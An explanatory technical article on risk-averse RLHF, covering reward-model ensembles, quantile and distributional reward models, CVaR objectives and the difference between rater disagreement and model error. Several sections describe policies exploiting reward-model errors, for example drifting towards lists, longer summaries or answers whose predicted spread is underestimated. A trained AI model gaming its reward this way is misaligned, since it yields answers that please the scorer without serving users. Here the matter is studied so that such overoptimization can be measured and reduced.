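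In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways to combine scores from several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance between models. Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 9, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and all give a second answer 4.8. The mean ranks the first answer higher, 5 to 4.8, though one model probably overrated it. The minimum ranks the second higher, 4.8 to 4, and so does the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, 4.8 to 3.

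Caution about the reward model's errors uses the same calculation as optimizing low quantiles of predicted human scores, but across reward models instead of raters. Each number is one model's estimate of a single score, so a low one may be that model's mistake.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Coste and colleagues used a set-up introduced by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A large "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgment and labelled the training comparisons. Five smaller models learned from those labels, and the gold model then scored the policy's answers. Human raters typically agree only 60 to 75 percent of the time, so in one version they also flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

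Best-of-n samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score. With this method, the ensembles improved final gold scores by up to about 30 percent over single reward models, and by up to about 75 percent with flipped labels. There was no over-optimization for n up to 12,500 when using the minimum or the variance penalty, but there was when using the mean with noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious scores reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with weight κ = 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it required κ = 0.2, which did lower performance noticeably.

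Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on real human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

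The experimenters measured, using a larger reward model, how often the chosen summary of a Reddit post beat one from the starting model. The chosen summary won 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90 percent with five from different pretraining runs. The five-model figures use the mean of the scores, which was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them. Taking the minimum was worse overall, although the cautious scores did slightly better than the mean when the reward models were small.

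Eisenstein and colleagues also had to change the training loss before they could use the minimum. Each model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt, so the minimum could simply select the model with the lowest zero point. They added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes. About 8 percent of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, compared with about 50 percent after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these shared mistakes to the models extrapolating in the same wrong way far from the training data.

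Later work reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared network and also reduced over-optimization. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other approaches, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. None of these methods removes the problem of shared errors.

Afrin and Shihab measured how much shared errors matter. If J models have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the ensemble's mean error is

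σ² · (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) · ρ)

In their tests, four models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 1.8 independent ones.

They also prove that the models' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every model gives an answer an 8, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every model overrates it by three points. To tell which, a developer needs outside evidence, such as human ratings or a program that checks the answer.

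Afrin and Shihab then compared ways of combining five scoring models on 120 school-level maths problems, choosing among 32 answers to each. Using the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, while using the minimum score or penalizing disagreement between the models each gave a correct answer for 13. That difference is too small to separate the methods. Ensembles of five chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models and inflated scores less. The test covered only one kind of task, and it was hard, since the small language model that wrote the answers got only 3 percent of them right.

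Another approach is to estimate directly when a reward model is likely to be wrong. Zou and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Yu, Wu and Block that trains a separate error model and lowers the scores of unusual answers.

### Where the two get mixed up

In large-scale use, several ratings of the same answer are usually unavailable, as Zou and colleagues note. When the reward model badly mispredicts an answer's only rating, we can't tell from the data whether other people would have disagreed with the rater, the rater slipped, or the model missed something that everyone else can see.

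An ensemble's variance can come from noise in the labels as well as from the reward model's errors. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, their reward models disagreed much more from the start of training, so label noise appeared as model error. With unlimited data, label noise would no longer make the models disagree. If 60 percent of people prefer one answer to another, a Bradley–Terry model of that pair converges to a score difference of 0.41. Every member of the ensemble would reach that figure, so the variance would be zero even though 40 percent of people prefer the other answer.

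A distributional reward model can make the opposite mistake. Dorka's model predicts quantiles of the scores people gave for qualities such as helpfulness. For the 5 percent quantile, training penalizes a prediction that is too high 19 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the prediction moves down until about 5 percent of scores are below it. The prediction depends on a fixed set of numerical features that a language model computes from the text. If two answers have nearly the same features but different scores, the predicted range widens. The scores may differ because the raters disagreed or because the features missed a factual error that any rater would notice. Dorka's method treats the whole range as aleatoric in both cases.

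The method of Zou and colleagues has a similar problem when it runs without several human ratings. It rewords an answer several times, scores each version with a reward model, and uses the standard deviation of the scores to represent human disagreement. But this standard deviation measures how sensitive the reward model is to wording. A political essay that divides readers might get the same score under every rewording, while the scores for a correct sum might vary even though nobody disputes it. Zou and colleagues report that the measure partly tracks human disagreement, but they describe it as a screening signal, not a calibrated estimate.

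They also use mean minus λs in two ways. In their confidence bound, λ falls as ratings accumulate. In practice, they suggest choosing λ on held-out data and treating it as a setting for how much risk to accept. Their appendix clearly distinguishes estimation error from real disagreement, but with a fixed λ, the penalty doesn't shrink as estimation error does. Suppose a developer sets λ = 0.5 because the standard error with four raters is half the standard deviation. For A, the penalty is 1.2 points. If the developer keeps λ = 0.5 after collecting 400 ratings, the penalty is still 1.2 points, ten times the standard error, and has become a permanent penalty for disagreement.

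Training on a low quantile doesn't prevent over-optimization. The 5 percent quantile is also a prediction, and a policy trained to raise it will learn to give answers for which the prediction is too high. If a distributional reward model overestimates the low quantile of every answer in list form, risk-averse training will produce more lists.

### Using both

A developer can apply both kinds of caution in two steps. Zou and colleagues first compute an entropic value V for each answer under each of several reward models, which penalizes disagreement. They then combine the models' values:

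combined value = −(1/γ) · log( average over models of exp(−γV) )

This is the entropic formula again, with reward models in place of raters and γ in place of β.

In the variance example, the two reward models of A have entropic values of 5.3 and 2.35 at β = 0.5, which average 3.8. The combined value is 3.3 with γ = 0.5 and close to 2.35 with a very large γ. Setting γ equal to β gives the same result as pooling the two models' predicted ratings and scoring them once, so it doesn't distinguish model error from disagreement among raters. With separate settings, β can control how much weight unhappy raters get and γ how far to distrust the models. As the models' predictions converge, the penalty for model error disappears, but the penalty for disagreement among raters remains.

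Zou and colleagues tested this with three reward models. Their basic method scored higher than ordinary best-of-n in 278 comparisons, tied in 173 and scored lower in 49. The same three models also did the evaluation, so an error shared by all three would not have counted against the method. Each model's spread came from a stand-in for human disagreement, by default the rewording measure, so the experiment didn't test caution about real disagreement and model error together.

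## How does it differ from avoiding a model's own worst answers?

A language model writes different answers to the same prompt, and some are much worse than others. Most work called "risk-averse" fine-tuning tries to improve these worst answers, the output tail, by giving each answer a single score and concentrating on those that score lowest. Training on the low end of predicted human judgment instead concentrates on the people who like each answer least.

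### Two formulas

Both approaches can use CVaR, the average of the worst share α of scores. Let y be an answer that the policy writes, i a rater, and Rᵢ(y) that rater's score for y. Without the KL penalty, the two objectives are

Low end over raters = average over y of { CVaR over i of Rᵢ(y) }

Low end over answers = CVaR over y of { average over i of Rᵢ(y) }

The first formula finds the least favourable ratings of each answer and then averages across answers, so a rare bad answer lowers the average only in proportion to how often the policy writes it. The second averages each answer's ratings first, so a score of 5 could mean that every rater gave a 5, or that half gave a 9 and half gave a 1.

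Suppose α is 5 percent and a developer compares three policies on one prompt. The divisive policy always writes answer A from the earlier example, which 90 percent of raters give a 9 and 10 percent give a 1. The erratic policy usually writes an answer that everyone gives a 9, but 5 percent of the time it writes garbled text that everyone gives a 1. The steady policy always writes answer B, which everyone gives a 7.

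| Policy | Mean | Low end over raters | Low end over answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 8.2 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Erratic | 8.6 | 8.6 | 1 |
| Steady | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The first formula favours the erratic policy and the second favours the divisive one. Each formula's favourite comes last under the other.

### Training on the worst answers in a batch

Chaudhary and colleagues call their method risk-averse RLHF. It simplifies an older technique, the CVaR policy gradient, which samples a batch of answers, finds the α-quantile of their scores and gives each answer a weight:

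weight = (score − cut-off) / (α × batch size) if the score is at or below the cut-off, and 0 otherwise

The weights are zero or negative, so training makes the worst answers less likely, especially those far below the cut-off. Answers above the cut-off have no effect. The version for language models works as follows:

1. Start from a model that has already trained on positive or non-toxic text.
2. Sample a batch of B prompts and write an answer to each.
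3. Score every answer with a fixed reward model.
4. Keep the B₀ answers with the lowest scores and discard the rest.
5. Update the policy on those answers with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the usual KL penalty. Raise κ if the policy has drifted further from its starting model than a target allows, and lower it if the drift is below the target.
6. Repeat, reducing B₀ on a schedule.

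The schedule keeps the whole batch for the first i₀ rounds, then reduces the number of answers kept, B₀, linearly to αB, where B is the batch size. For example, if training lasts 100 rounds with 100 answers in each, α is 0.4, and the reduction runs from round 30 to round 95, then training uses all 100 answers up to round 30, 64 in round 69, and 40 from round 95 onwards. Chaudhary and colleagues introduce caution gradually because a policy that trains only on its failures has too few good answers to learn from.

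Each batch mixes many prompts, so the lowest scores often belong to the hardest prompts. If a prompt is the start of an angry film review, even the policy's best continuation may score lower than an average continuation of a friendly review. The tail in this method therefore includes both answers to difficult prompts and answers that scored low by chance.

The experiments used three text-completion tasks. In the first, based on IMDB film reviews, the model had to finish a review in a positive tone. In the other two, based on the Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts datasets, it had to continue a text without toxic language. Automatic classifiers provided the scores, and higher is better in every row below. The figures are averages over the most negative or toxic test prompts.

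| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| IMDB, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) are both very small by current standards. The gains on the two toxicity tasks are several times larger than the variation between training runs. The IMDB result for GPT-2 is less certain, since the standard deviation across three runs was 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. The GPT-J result comes from one run on only 70 percent of the training data.

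Risk-averse training made the model slightly less fluent. On IMDB, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of positive reviews, was 44.3 with ordinary RLHF and 47.4 with risk-averse training. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

In one published sample, the prompt was a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", and the classifier's score rose from −2.99 to +0.69. A reader might well rate this contradictory review lower than a consistently negative one.

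### Choosing the risk level at run time

Chaudhary and colleagues' method fixes α before training, so a developer who wants a different level of caution must train another model. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes α as an input along with the prompt. Their objective averages over many values of α and computes the CVaR of the policy's answers to each prompt separately, so it doesn't mix hard prompts with bad answers.

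Training uses the earlier CVaR formula with a learned cut-off η, which a second network predicts for each combination of prompt and α. With α = 0.1 and η = 5, a reward of 4 after the KL penalty counts as −5, while rewards of 6 and 9 both count as 5. The cut-off rises when less than a fraction α of the answers fall below it, and drops when more do.

To make the policy respond to α, Liu and colleagues add several small sets of parameters to the model's attention layers. A small gating network mixes them in proportions that depend on α. This adds about 1 percent to the parameter count and 8 percent to training time. Writing the risk level into the prompt added less overhead but gave less control.

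They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the values in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. On a task that required avoiding harmful answers, these were the average safety scores of the worst 20 percent of answers:

| Model | Score at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 |
| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 |
| Best of five models trained at fixed levels | 8.48 |
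| Single model with adjustable α | 8.54 |
| Trained only at α = 0.2 | 8.58 |

The adjustable model therefore nearly matched a model built for that exact setting, and it did so at the other untrained levels too. The same results are weaker evidence that the model needs to be adjustable. The model trained at α = 0.1 scored 9.14 on the worst 80 percent of answers, against 9.21 for the model trained specifically for that level, so permanent caution lowered the score only slightly. But the score measures only safety, and a user would choose a higher α to get more helpful or more varied answers. The gap was larger on film reviews, 0.79 against 0.91, but the standard deviations were about 0.25.

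Liu and colleagues did no human evaluation, and they offer no rule for choosing α. They also point out that someone could adjust α to make a model less cautious. For medical, legal and emergency uses, they recommend limiting α to a tested range and logging the choices.

### Constraints on the whole distribution

Another way to control the output tail is to add a constraint to training. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximizes reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Because the limit is on an average, many very safe answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

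*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced quantile-guided alignment, which lets a developer specify an improvement at any quantile of the policy's scores, on one reward or on several. The method enforces these targets by adding a term to the reward. In a simple case, a developer who wants the 5 percent quantile to be at least 3 can subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that scores below 3, and increase the penalty until fewer than 5 percent of answers score that low. On conversation and code-generation tasks, the method significantly improved the targeted tails while maintaining overall performance.

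Chittepu and colleagues compare the whole cost distribution of the trained policy with that of its starting model. Their method, RAD, samples answers from both, sorts the costs and measures the gap at each quantile. The constraint is

average over quantile levels q of max(starting cost at q − new cost at q, 0) ≥ margin

A multiplier on this constraint grows during training as long as the policy falls short of the margin. The gaps depend on sorted samples, which makes them hard to differentiate, so RAD uses a smoothed version from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

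The constraint counts improvements and ignores deteriorations, so a policy can satisfy it while some of its answers become more harmful. Suppose the starting model's cost is 0 at every level, and the new policy's cost is −30 for its better half of answers and +10 for its worse half. With the deterioration counted as zero, the average gap is 15, which satisfies a margin of 10. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the constraint guarantees a safer policy if no level gets worse, and they say such reversals usually shrink towards zero as training converges. A developer can also weight the quantiles. Counting only the highest-cost answers gives a CVaR constraint, which the policy in this example would fail.

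In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, the cost model judged 55 percent of the starting model's answers to the test prompts of BeaverTails, a safety dataset, to be safe. The figure was 93 percent for Safe RLHF and 97 percent for RAD with CVaR weights. Two other versions of RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, with 92 percent for equal weights and 88 percent for all the weight near one quantile, and the results of both varied widely between runs.

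The CVaR version had lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and the reward model rated its answers as less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's 28.6 percent of the time and more harmful 24.9 percent of the time, which is no clear difference. A version that gave gradually more weight to higher costs was judged less harmful than Safe RLHF 30.4 percent of the time and more harmful 20.7 percent of the time, and it was about as helpful.

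### Caution about drift

"Risk-aware" can also refer to the danger that a model drifts too far from its starting model and loses abilities, rather than to a tail of ratings or answers. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way. Its method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, by increasing the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

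The new method adds a term for drift. At each word or word fragment in an answer, it takes the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next one. It applies CVaR or the entropic value to the logarithms of these ratios, whereas an ordinary KL penalty would average them, and adds up the results along the answer. Training balances the preference term against the difference in drift between the two answers.

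On the Anthropic conversation data, models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters drifted less than with earlier methods and almost always predicted the preferred answer more accurately. On AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison with a baseline model, the better of two versions won 55.7 percent of the time after a correction for length, compared with 44.7 percent for DPO and 53.0 percent for the best competing method. Zhang and colleagues list conflict among human preferences as a different type of risk, which they say they don't address. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from largely the same group, covers training under safety constraints.

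### What output-tail methods do about disagreement

These methods can make a model less likely to give answers that nearly everyone would dislike, such as insults or broken code. But they can't protect a minority whose objections have already been averaged with everyone else's judgments, and they can leave that minority worse off.

Training a model to avoid its own worst answers can hurt a minority of users. In the college-admissions chatbot example, an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant has a mean rating of 7.7, against 7.1 for one that includes it. If the policy mentions the grant in 3 of 100 answers and the reward model scores answers by their mean rating, those three answers have the lowest scores in the batch. With α = 5 percent, the CVaR policy gradient makes them less likely, so the 5 percent of customers who need the information are less likely to get it.

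A better match between the reward model and average human opinion wouldn't change this. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to control the output tail when machine scores disagree with human ones. Solving that problem of model error still leaves open which humans the score should represent. Liu and colleagues suggest a future test in which people score several answers to each prompt and the developer averages the lowest scores. This would also miss disagreement among raters if the developer first averaged each answer's ratings.

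The limitation comes from the score, so the training procedure can stay the same. A developer could replace the reward in step 3 of Chaudhary and colleagues' method with a score that reflects the low end of raters' judgments. With quantile-guided alignment, a developer could in principle treat each group's predicted ratings as a separate reward with its own target.

### Penalizing both tails at once

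Suppose a developer takes the 5 percent CVaR over raters for each answer, then the 5 percent CVaR of those values over answers. The divisive and erratic policies both score 1, and the steady policy scores 7. The developer would then choose the steady policy, although its mean rating is the lowest of the three and 1.6 points below the erratic policy's.

The two penalties also multiply. At the 5 percent level, each can multiply the weight of a bad rating by up to 20, so together they can multiply it by up to 400. Earlier, answer C got an 8 from 97 percent of raters and a 1 from the other 3 percent. Suppose a policy writes C 5 percent of the time and otherwise writes an answer that everyone gives an 8, so only 0.15 percent of all ratings are a 1. The 5 percent CVaR of the pooled ratings is 7.79. If the developer instead applies CVaR in two steps, first over each answer's ratings and then over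 answers, the score is 3.8, because the worst 5 percent of answers are all C. In this example, a pooled CVaR at α = 0.25 percent gives the same score.

The entropic value avoids this compounding if β is the same for raters and for answers, because scoring in stages then gives the same result as pooling. A developer who cares more about one tail can give that tail a larger β.

Penalizing both tails also makes the estimate fragile. With 20 answers to a prompt and 20 ratings of each, the two-step CVaR at 5 percent depends only on the lowest of the 400 ratings, so a single careless rater can determine it.

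## How is a language model trained on the low end of predicted ratings?

Developers train a policy on the low end of predicted ratings by changing the reward in step 3 of RLHF and leaving the rest of that step alone:

1. The policy writes an answer, and a distributional reward model predicts the range of ratings it would get.
2. A formula reduces that range to one low-end score, such as the 5 percent CVaR.
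3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to raise its average low-end score, with the usual KL penalty.

This needs no new algorithm. PPO and similar methods take one number for each sampled answer, then make answers with high numbers more likely and answers with low numbers less likely. They rely on the identity

gradient of the average score = average over y of { score(y) · ∇ log π(y) }

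where π(y) is the policy's probability of writing answer y. The identity holds for any score that stays the same as the policy changes. The 5 percent CVaR over an answer's raters meets this condition, because it depends on the answer and the raters and not on how often the policy writes the answer. A CVaR over the policy's own answers doesn't meet it. There the cut-off between bad and acceptable answers moves during training, so Chaudhary and colleagues had to sort each batch and discard the better answers.

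### The policy that training aims for

The solution given earlier for ordinary RLHF holds for any score s(y). In symbols, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight κ is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(s(y)/κ) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting model, and Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(s(y)/κ) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one line of algebra. Substituting π* into the training objective gives

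average of s − κ · KL(π ‖ π₀) = κ · log Z − κ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the maximizer.

Suppose the starting model writes the earlier answers A, B and C equally often, and κ = 1. A tenth of raters give A a 1, everyone gives B a 7, and 3 percent give C a 1. The best policy under each score is as follows:

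| Score used as reward | A | B | C | Average rating | Share of ratings that are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 7.66 | 4.3% |
| Mean | 51% | 15% | 34% | 7.88 | 6.1% |
| 5% quantile | 0.1% | 27% | 73% | 7.58 | 2.2% |
| 5% CVaR | 0.2% | 96% | 4% | 7.03 | 0.1% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 15% | 51% | 34% | 7.45 | 2.5% |
| Entropic value (β = 0.5) | 10% | 53% | 37% | 7.41 | 2.1% |

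Training on the mean makes the lowest ratings more common than before training, because it favours A. Training on the CVaR almost eliminates them, but lowers the average rating below the starting model's.

The CVaR policy is also much sharper, meaning that it puts nearly all its probability on one answer. The means of A and B are 1.2 points apart, and their CVaRs are 6 points apart. With κ = 1, the exponential turns a gap of 1.2 into a factor of 3.3 and a gap of 6 into a factor of 403. The KL distance from the starting model is about nine times as large for the CVaR policy as for the mean-trained one. A developer who switches from the mean to the CVaR and keeps κ the same changes both the objective and the distance from the starting model, and can't tell which change caused a difference in the answers. With κ = 5, the CVaR policy writes A 16 percent of the time, B 55 percent and C 29 percent,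 and it stays about as close to the starting model as the mean-trained policy does with κ = 1.

Low-end scores can differ more between answers than mean scores do when some answers divide people much more than others, but this isn't always so. The mean minus one standard deviation spans 1.2 points here, the same as the mean, but puts the answers in the opposite order. The gaps can even shrink if the best-liked answers are also the most divisive.

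Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer algorithm, removes much of this difference in scale. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*). In a group with one A, one B and one C, the means become 1.08, −1.33 and 0.25, and the CVaRs become −1.20, 1.25 and −0.05. The two sets of numbers affect the policy about equally strongly, so a κ that suits one should roughly suit the other.

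### Quantile reward models

Dorka carried out the whole procedure with his quantile reward model, which scores an answer in five steps:

1. A Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, already trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model, converts the prompt and answer into numerical features. Its parameters stay fixed.
2. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, honesty or the readability of code, 19 linear regressions predict the quantiles of the score at levels 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 95 percent. The training scores come from eight datasets, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with at most 60,000 examples per attribute.
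3. A small gating network reads only the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. The weights add up to one. This network learns from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the average of the combined quantiles as the answer's score.
4. The combined quantile at each level is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at that level.
5. The reward is an exponential utility, the average of −exp(−λr) over the 19 combined quantiles r.

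The exponential utility ranks answers in the same order as the entropic value with β = λ, but the two train the policy differently. With λ = 0.5, the exact utilities of A, B and C are −0.071, −0.030 and −0.036. At κ = 1, differences this small barely change the policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 32.5, 33.8 and 33.7 percent. Training on the entropic values gives 10, 53 and 37 percent. A developer therefore has to choose λ and κ together, and Dorka's paper gives no value for either.

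The lowest level the model predicts is 5 percent, so the 3 percent of raters who give C a 1 lie below all 19 levels. Even a perfect quantile model would score C as if everyone gave it an 8 and rank it above B.

The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. ArmoRM, which has a similar design but predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8, and the Bradley–Terry model that supplied the features scored 83.6. Predicting a range therefore didn't reduce accuracy. But the RewardBench score depends only on the average of the range, so it doesn't show whether the low end is accurate.

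Dorka fine-tuned another 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model as the policy, using the preferred answers in the Anthropic conversation data. He then trained two versions with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that here samples two answers per prompt and scores each by its reward minus the other's. The cautious version used the exponential utility as its reward, and the other used the average of the predicted range. The cautious version ended with higher predicted quantiles from the 5 to the 25 percent level, and the two versions had about the same predicted average.

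Dorka concludes that the cautious policy writes fewer extremely poor answers. The evidence for this is weak because the same reward model was used to train the policy and score its answers, and no person or second reward model rated them. If the cautious policy learned a style whose low quantiles the model overrates, that would appear as an improvement in the evaluation. The predicted quantiles also describe how raters' judgments of a typical answer vary, not how bad the policy's worst answers are.

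### Averaging quantiles across attributes

Step 4 of Dorka's method can hide a conflict between attributes. Suppose an answer is certain to score 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, and the gating network weights the two equally. Every helpfulness quantile is 1 and every safety quantile is 0, so the combined quantile is 0.5 at all 19 levels, just as it would be for an answer that everybody finds middling.

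Dorka labels the combined result a mixture distribution in a diagram of the method, but a true mixture would have half its probability at 0 and half at 1, as if half the raters judged only safety and the other half only helpfulness. With λ = 5, the exponential utility is −0.08 for the averaged quantiles and −0.50 for the mixture. Averaging therefore gives the policy the same utility for the dangerous answer as for a mediocre one that scores 0.5 on both attributes.

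Computing the mixture would take little extra work. A developer would apply the exponential utility to each attribute's quantiles separately, then average the 19 results using the gating weights. The mixture's score is never higher than the score from averaged quantiles, and it is lower whenever the attributes' quantiles differ. But both methods give the same mean, and the gating network's training and the RewardBench score depend only on the mean, so neither can show which method is better.

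The choice depends on what the weights represent. If each rater adds up scores on every attribute, a weighted total is the right quantity. Averaging quantiles then amounts to assuming that the raters who like an answer least on one attribute also like it least on every other. For the exponential utility, this is the most cautious assumption about a total. If different raters use different criteria, as in the Anthropic data that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied, the mixture is right, and averaging removes the disagreement that a distributional reward model is supposed to record.

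### A range that comes from scarce comparisons

A policy can also train on the low end of a range of predicted ratings that has little to do with disagreement. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents UA-PbRL, a method that is cautious about answers that appear in only a few comparisons. In the terms used earlier, this is model-error pessimism with a CVaR.

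In its simplest form, the method counts an answer's wins and losses, starting each count at 1. The two counts define a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of the chance that the answer beats an average one. The curve has a standard deviation of 0.18 for an answer that won 3 of 4 comparisons and 0.02 for one that won 300 of 400. Both answers lost a quarter of their comparisons, so the disagreement is the same, but the second curve is about eight times narrower. For text and other large domains, a neural network estimates the counts.

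The Beta distribution is then the prior, or starting belief, for the reward. UA-PbRL draws a reward from its current prediction and moves it several steps towards the value that best fits both the prior and the comparisons. It trains the predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ to reduce the squared gap between the drawn reward and the updated one.

This loss is an odd way to learn a spread, because if the updates ran until every draw reached the same best value t, the average loss would be (μ − t)² + σ², which is smallest when σ is zero. Xu and colleagues stop after a fixed number of updates and argue that the remaining differences between draws carry information about the uncertainty. The spread therefore depends partly on when the updates stop.

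*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found that the predicted spread can collapse under a loss of the same general form, the squared error of a random draw. In a test with artificial noise, the predicted spread was 22 times smaller than the true noise and didn't follow its changes. In the released simulator, each network's predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than its one-step prediction error. The spread didn't collapse in Xu and colleagues' smallest test, where simulated agents crossed a grid by a long safe route or a shorter one with random disturbances. Their model predicted a wider range for the risky route, which had fewer comparisons per path.

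The same test shows where the range came from. Xu and colleagues raised the share of comparisons that the risky route was expected to win from 60 to 80 percent. Disagreement falls as that share moves away from 50 percent, but the difference in predicted spread between the routes stayed about the same, and only the difference in their means grew.

UA-PbRL trains the policy by estimating quantiles of the total future reward and maximising their 10 percent CVaR. That total also varies with chance events after each step, so UA-PbRL needs a modified reinforcement learning algorithm, whereas Dorka's method does not.

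For the language-model experiment, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a Llama-3 model with 8 billion. They used 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harm, and gave priority to the safer answers. GPT-4o then compared each fine-tuned model with its starting model on 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm, judging safety first and quality second. These are the shares of comparisons that the fine-tuned models won:

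| Method | TinyLlama | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 53.2% | 59.3% |
| Gaussian distributional preference learning with cautious training | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| UA-PbRL | 61.1% | 65.7% |

With 280 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points. The two cautious methods differ by the equivalent of one prompt for TinyLlama and eight for Llama-3, so the experiment doesn't show that caution about scarce data works better than caution about disagreement. The gains over ordinary RLHF are larger and appear with both models, but they are at most about two standard errors.

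Xu and colleagues explain the gains by saying that harmful text is rare in the training data, so the reward model is less certain about it and the cautious policy avoids it. Harmful text was rare because they chose the 10,000 comparisons so that safe answers outnumbered harmful ones. If refusals were rare in the dataset instead, the same method could make a policy avoid refusing.

### Exploiting an error in the predicted spread

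A policy trained on the mean predicted rating can exploit only errors in that mean, but one trained on the low end of the predicted ratings can also exploit errors in their predicted spread.

Suppose two answers both have a true mean rating of 7 and a true standard deviation of 2. A Gaussian reward model predicts both means correctly, but it predicts a standard deviation of 2 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second. Training on the mean treats the answers as equal. The predicted 5 percent quantiles are 3.7 and 6.2, so training on the quantile with κ = 1 multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 12, even though raters disagree equally about both.

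CVaR can magnify the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model predicts that 2 percent of raters will give C a 1, when the true share is 3 percent. The predicted mean is then 0.07 points too high, and the predicted 5 percent CVaR is 1.4 points too high. The CVaR error is 20 times as large because the 5 percent CVaR can give the unhappiest raters 20 times their weight in the mean.

Choosing the answer with the highest score makes this worse. In the earlier example, the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of one point, and the best-scoring of ten equally good answers was overrated by 1.5 points on average. If the predicted mean and predicted standard deviation have independent errors of that size, the top-scoring answer's 5 percent quantile is overestimated by about 3 points on average.

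Some errors in the predicted spread turn cautious training into ordinary training. If the predicted standard deviation shrinks to zero, every low-end score equals the mean. If it is the same for every answer, the low quantile ranks answers just as the mean does. In the robot study, replacing the faulty loss with a standard one stopped the predicted spread from collapsing, but the spread was then almost the same for every input. Fang and colleagues found a related problem in a Gaussian reward model trained only on comparisons, whose predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. If the standard deviation rises linearly with the mean, the 5 percent quantile adds no information, because it ranks answers as the mean does when the slope is below 0.61 and in reverse when it is above.

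The predicted spread is likely to be least accurate for the answers that training favours, because the policy drifts away from the reward model's training data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this kind of error decision-dependent. A new style of answer may get a narrow predicted spread because it resembles older answers that nobody disputed.

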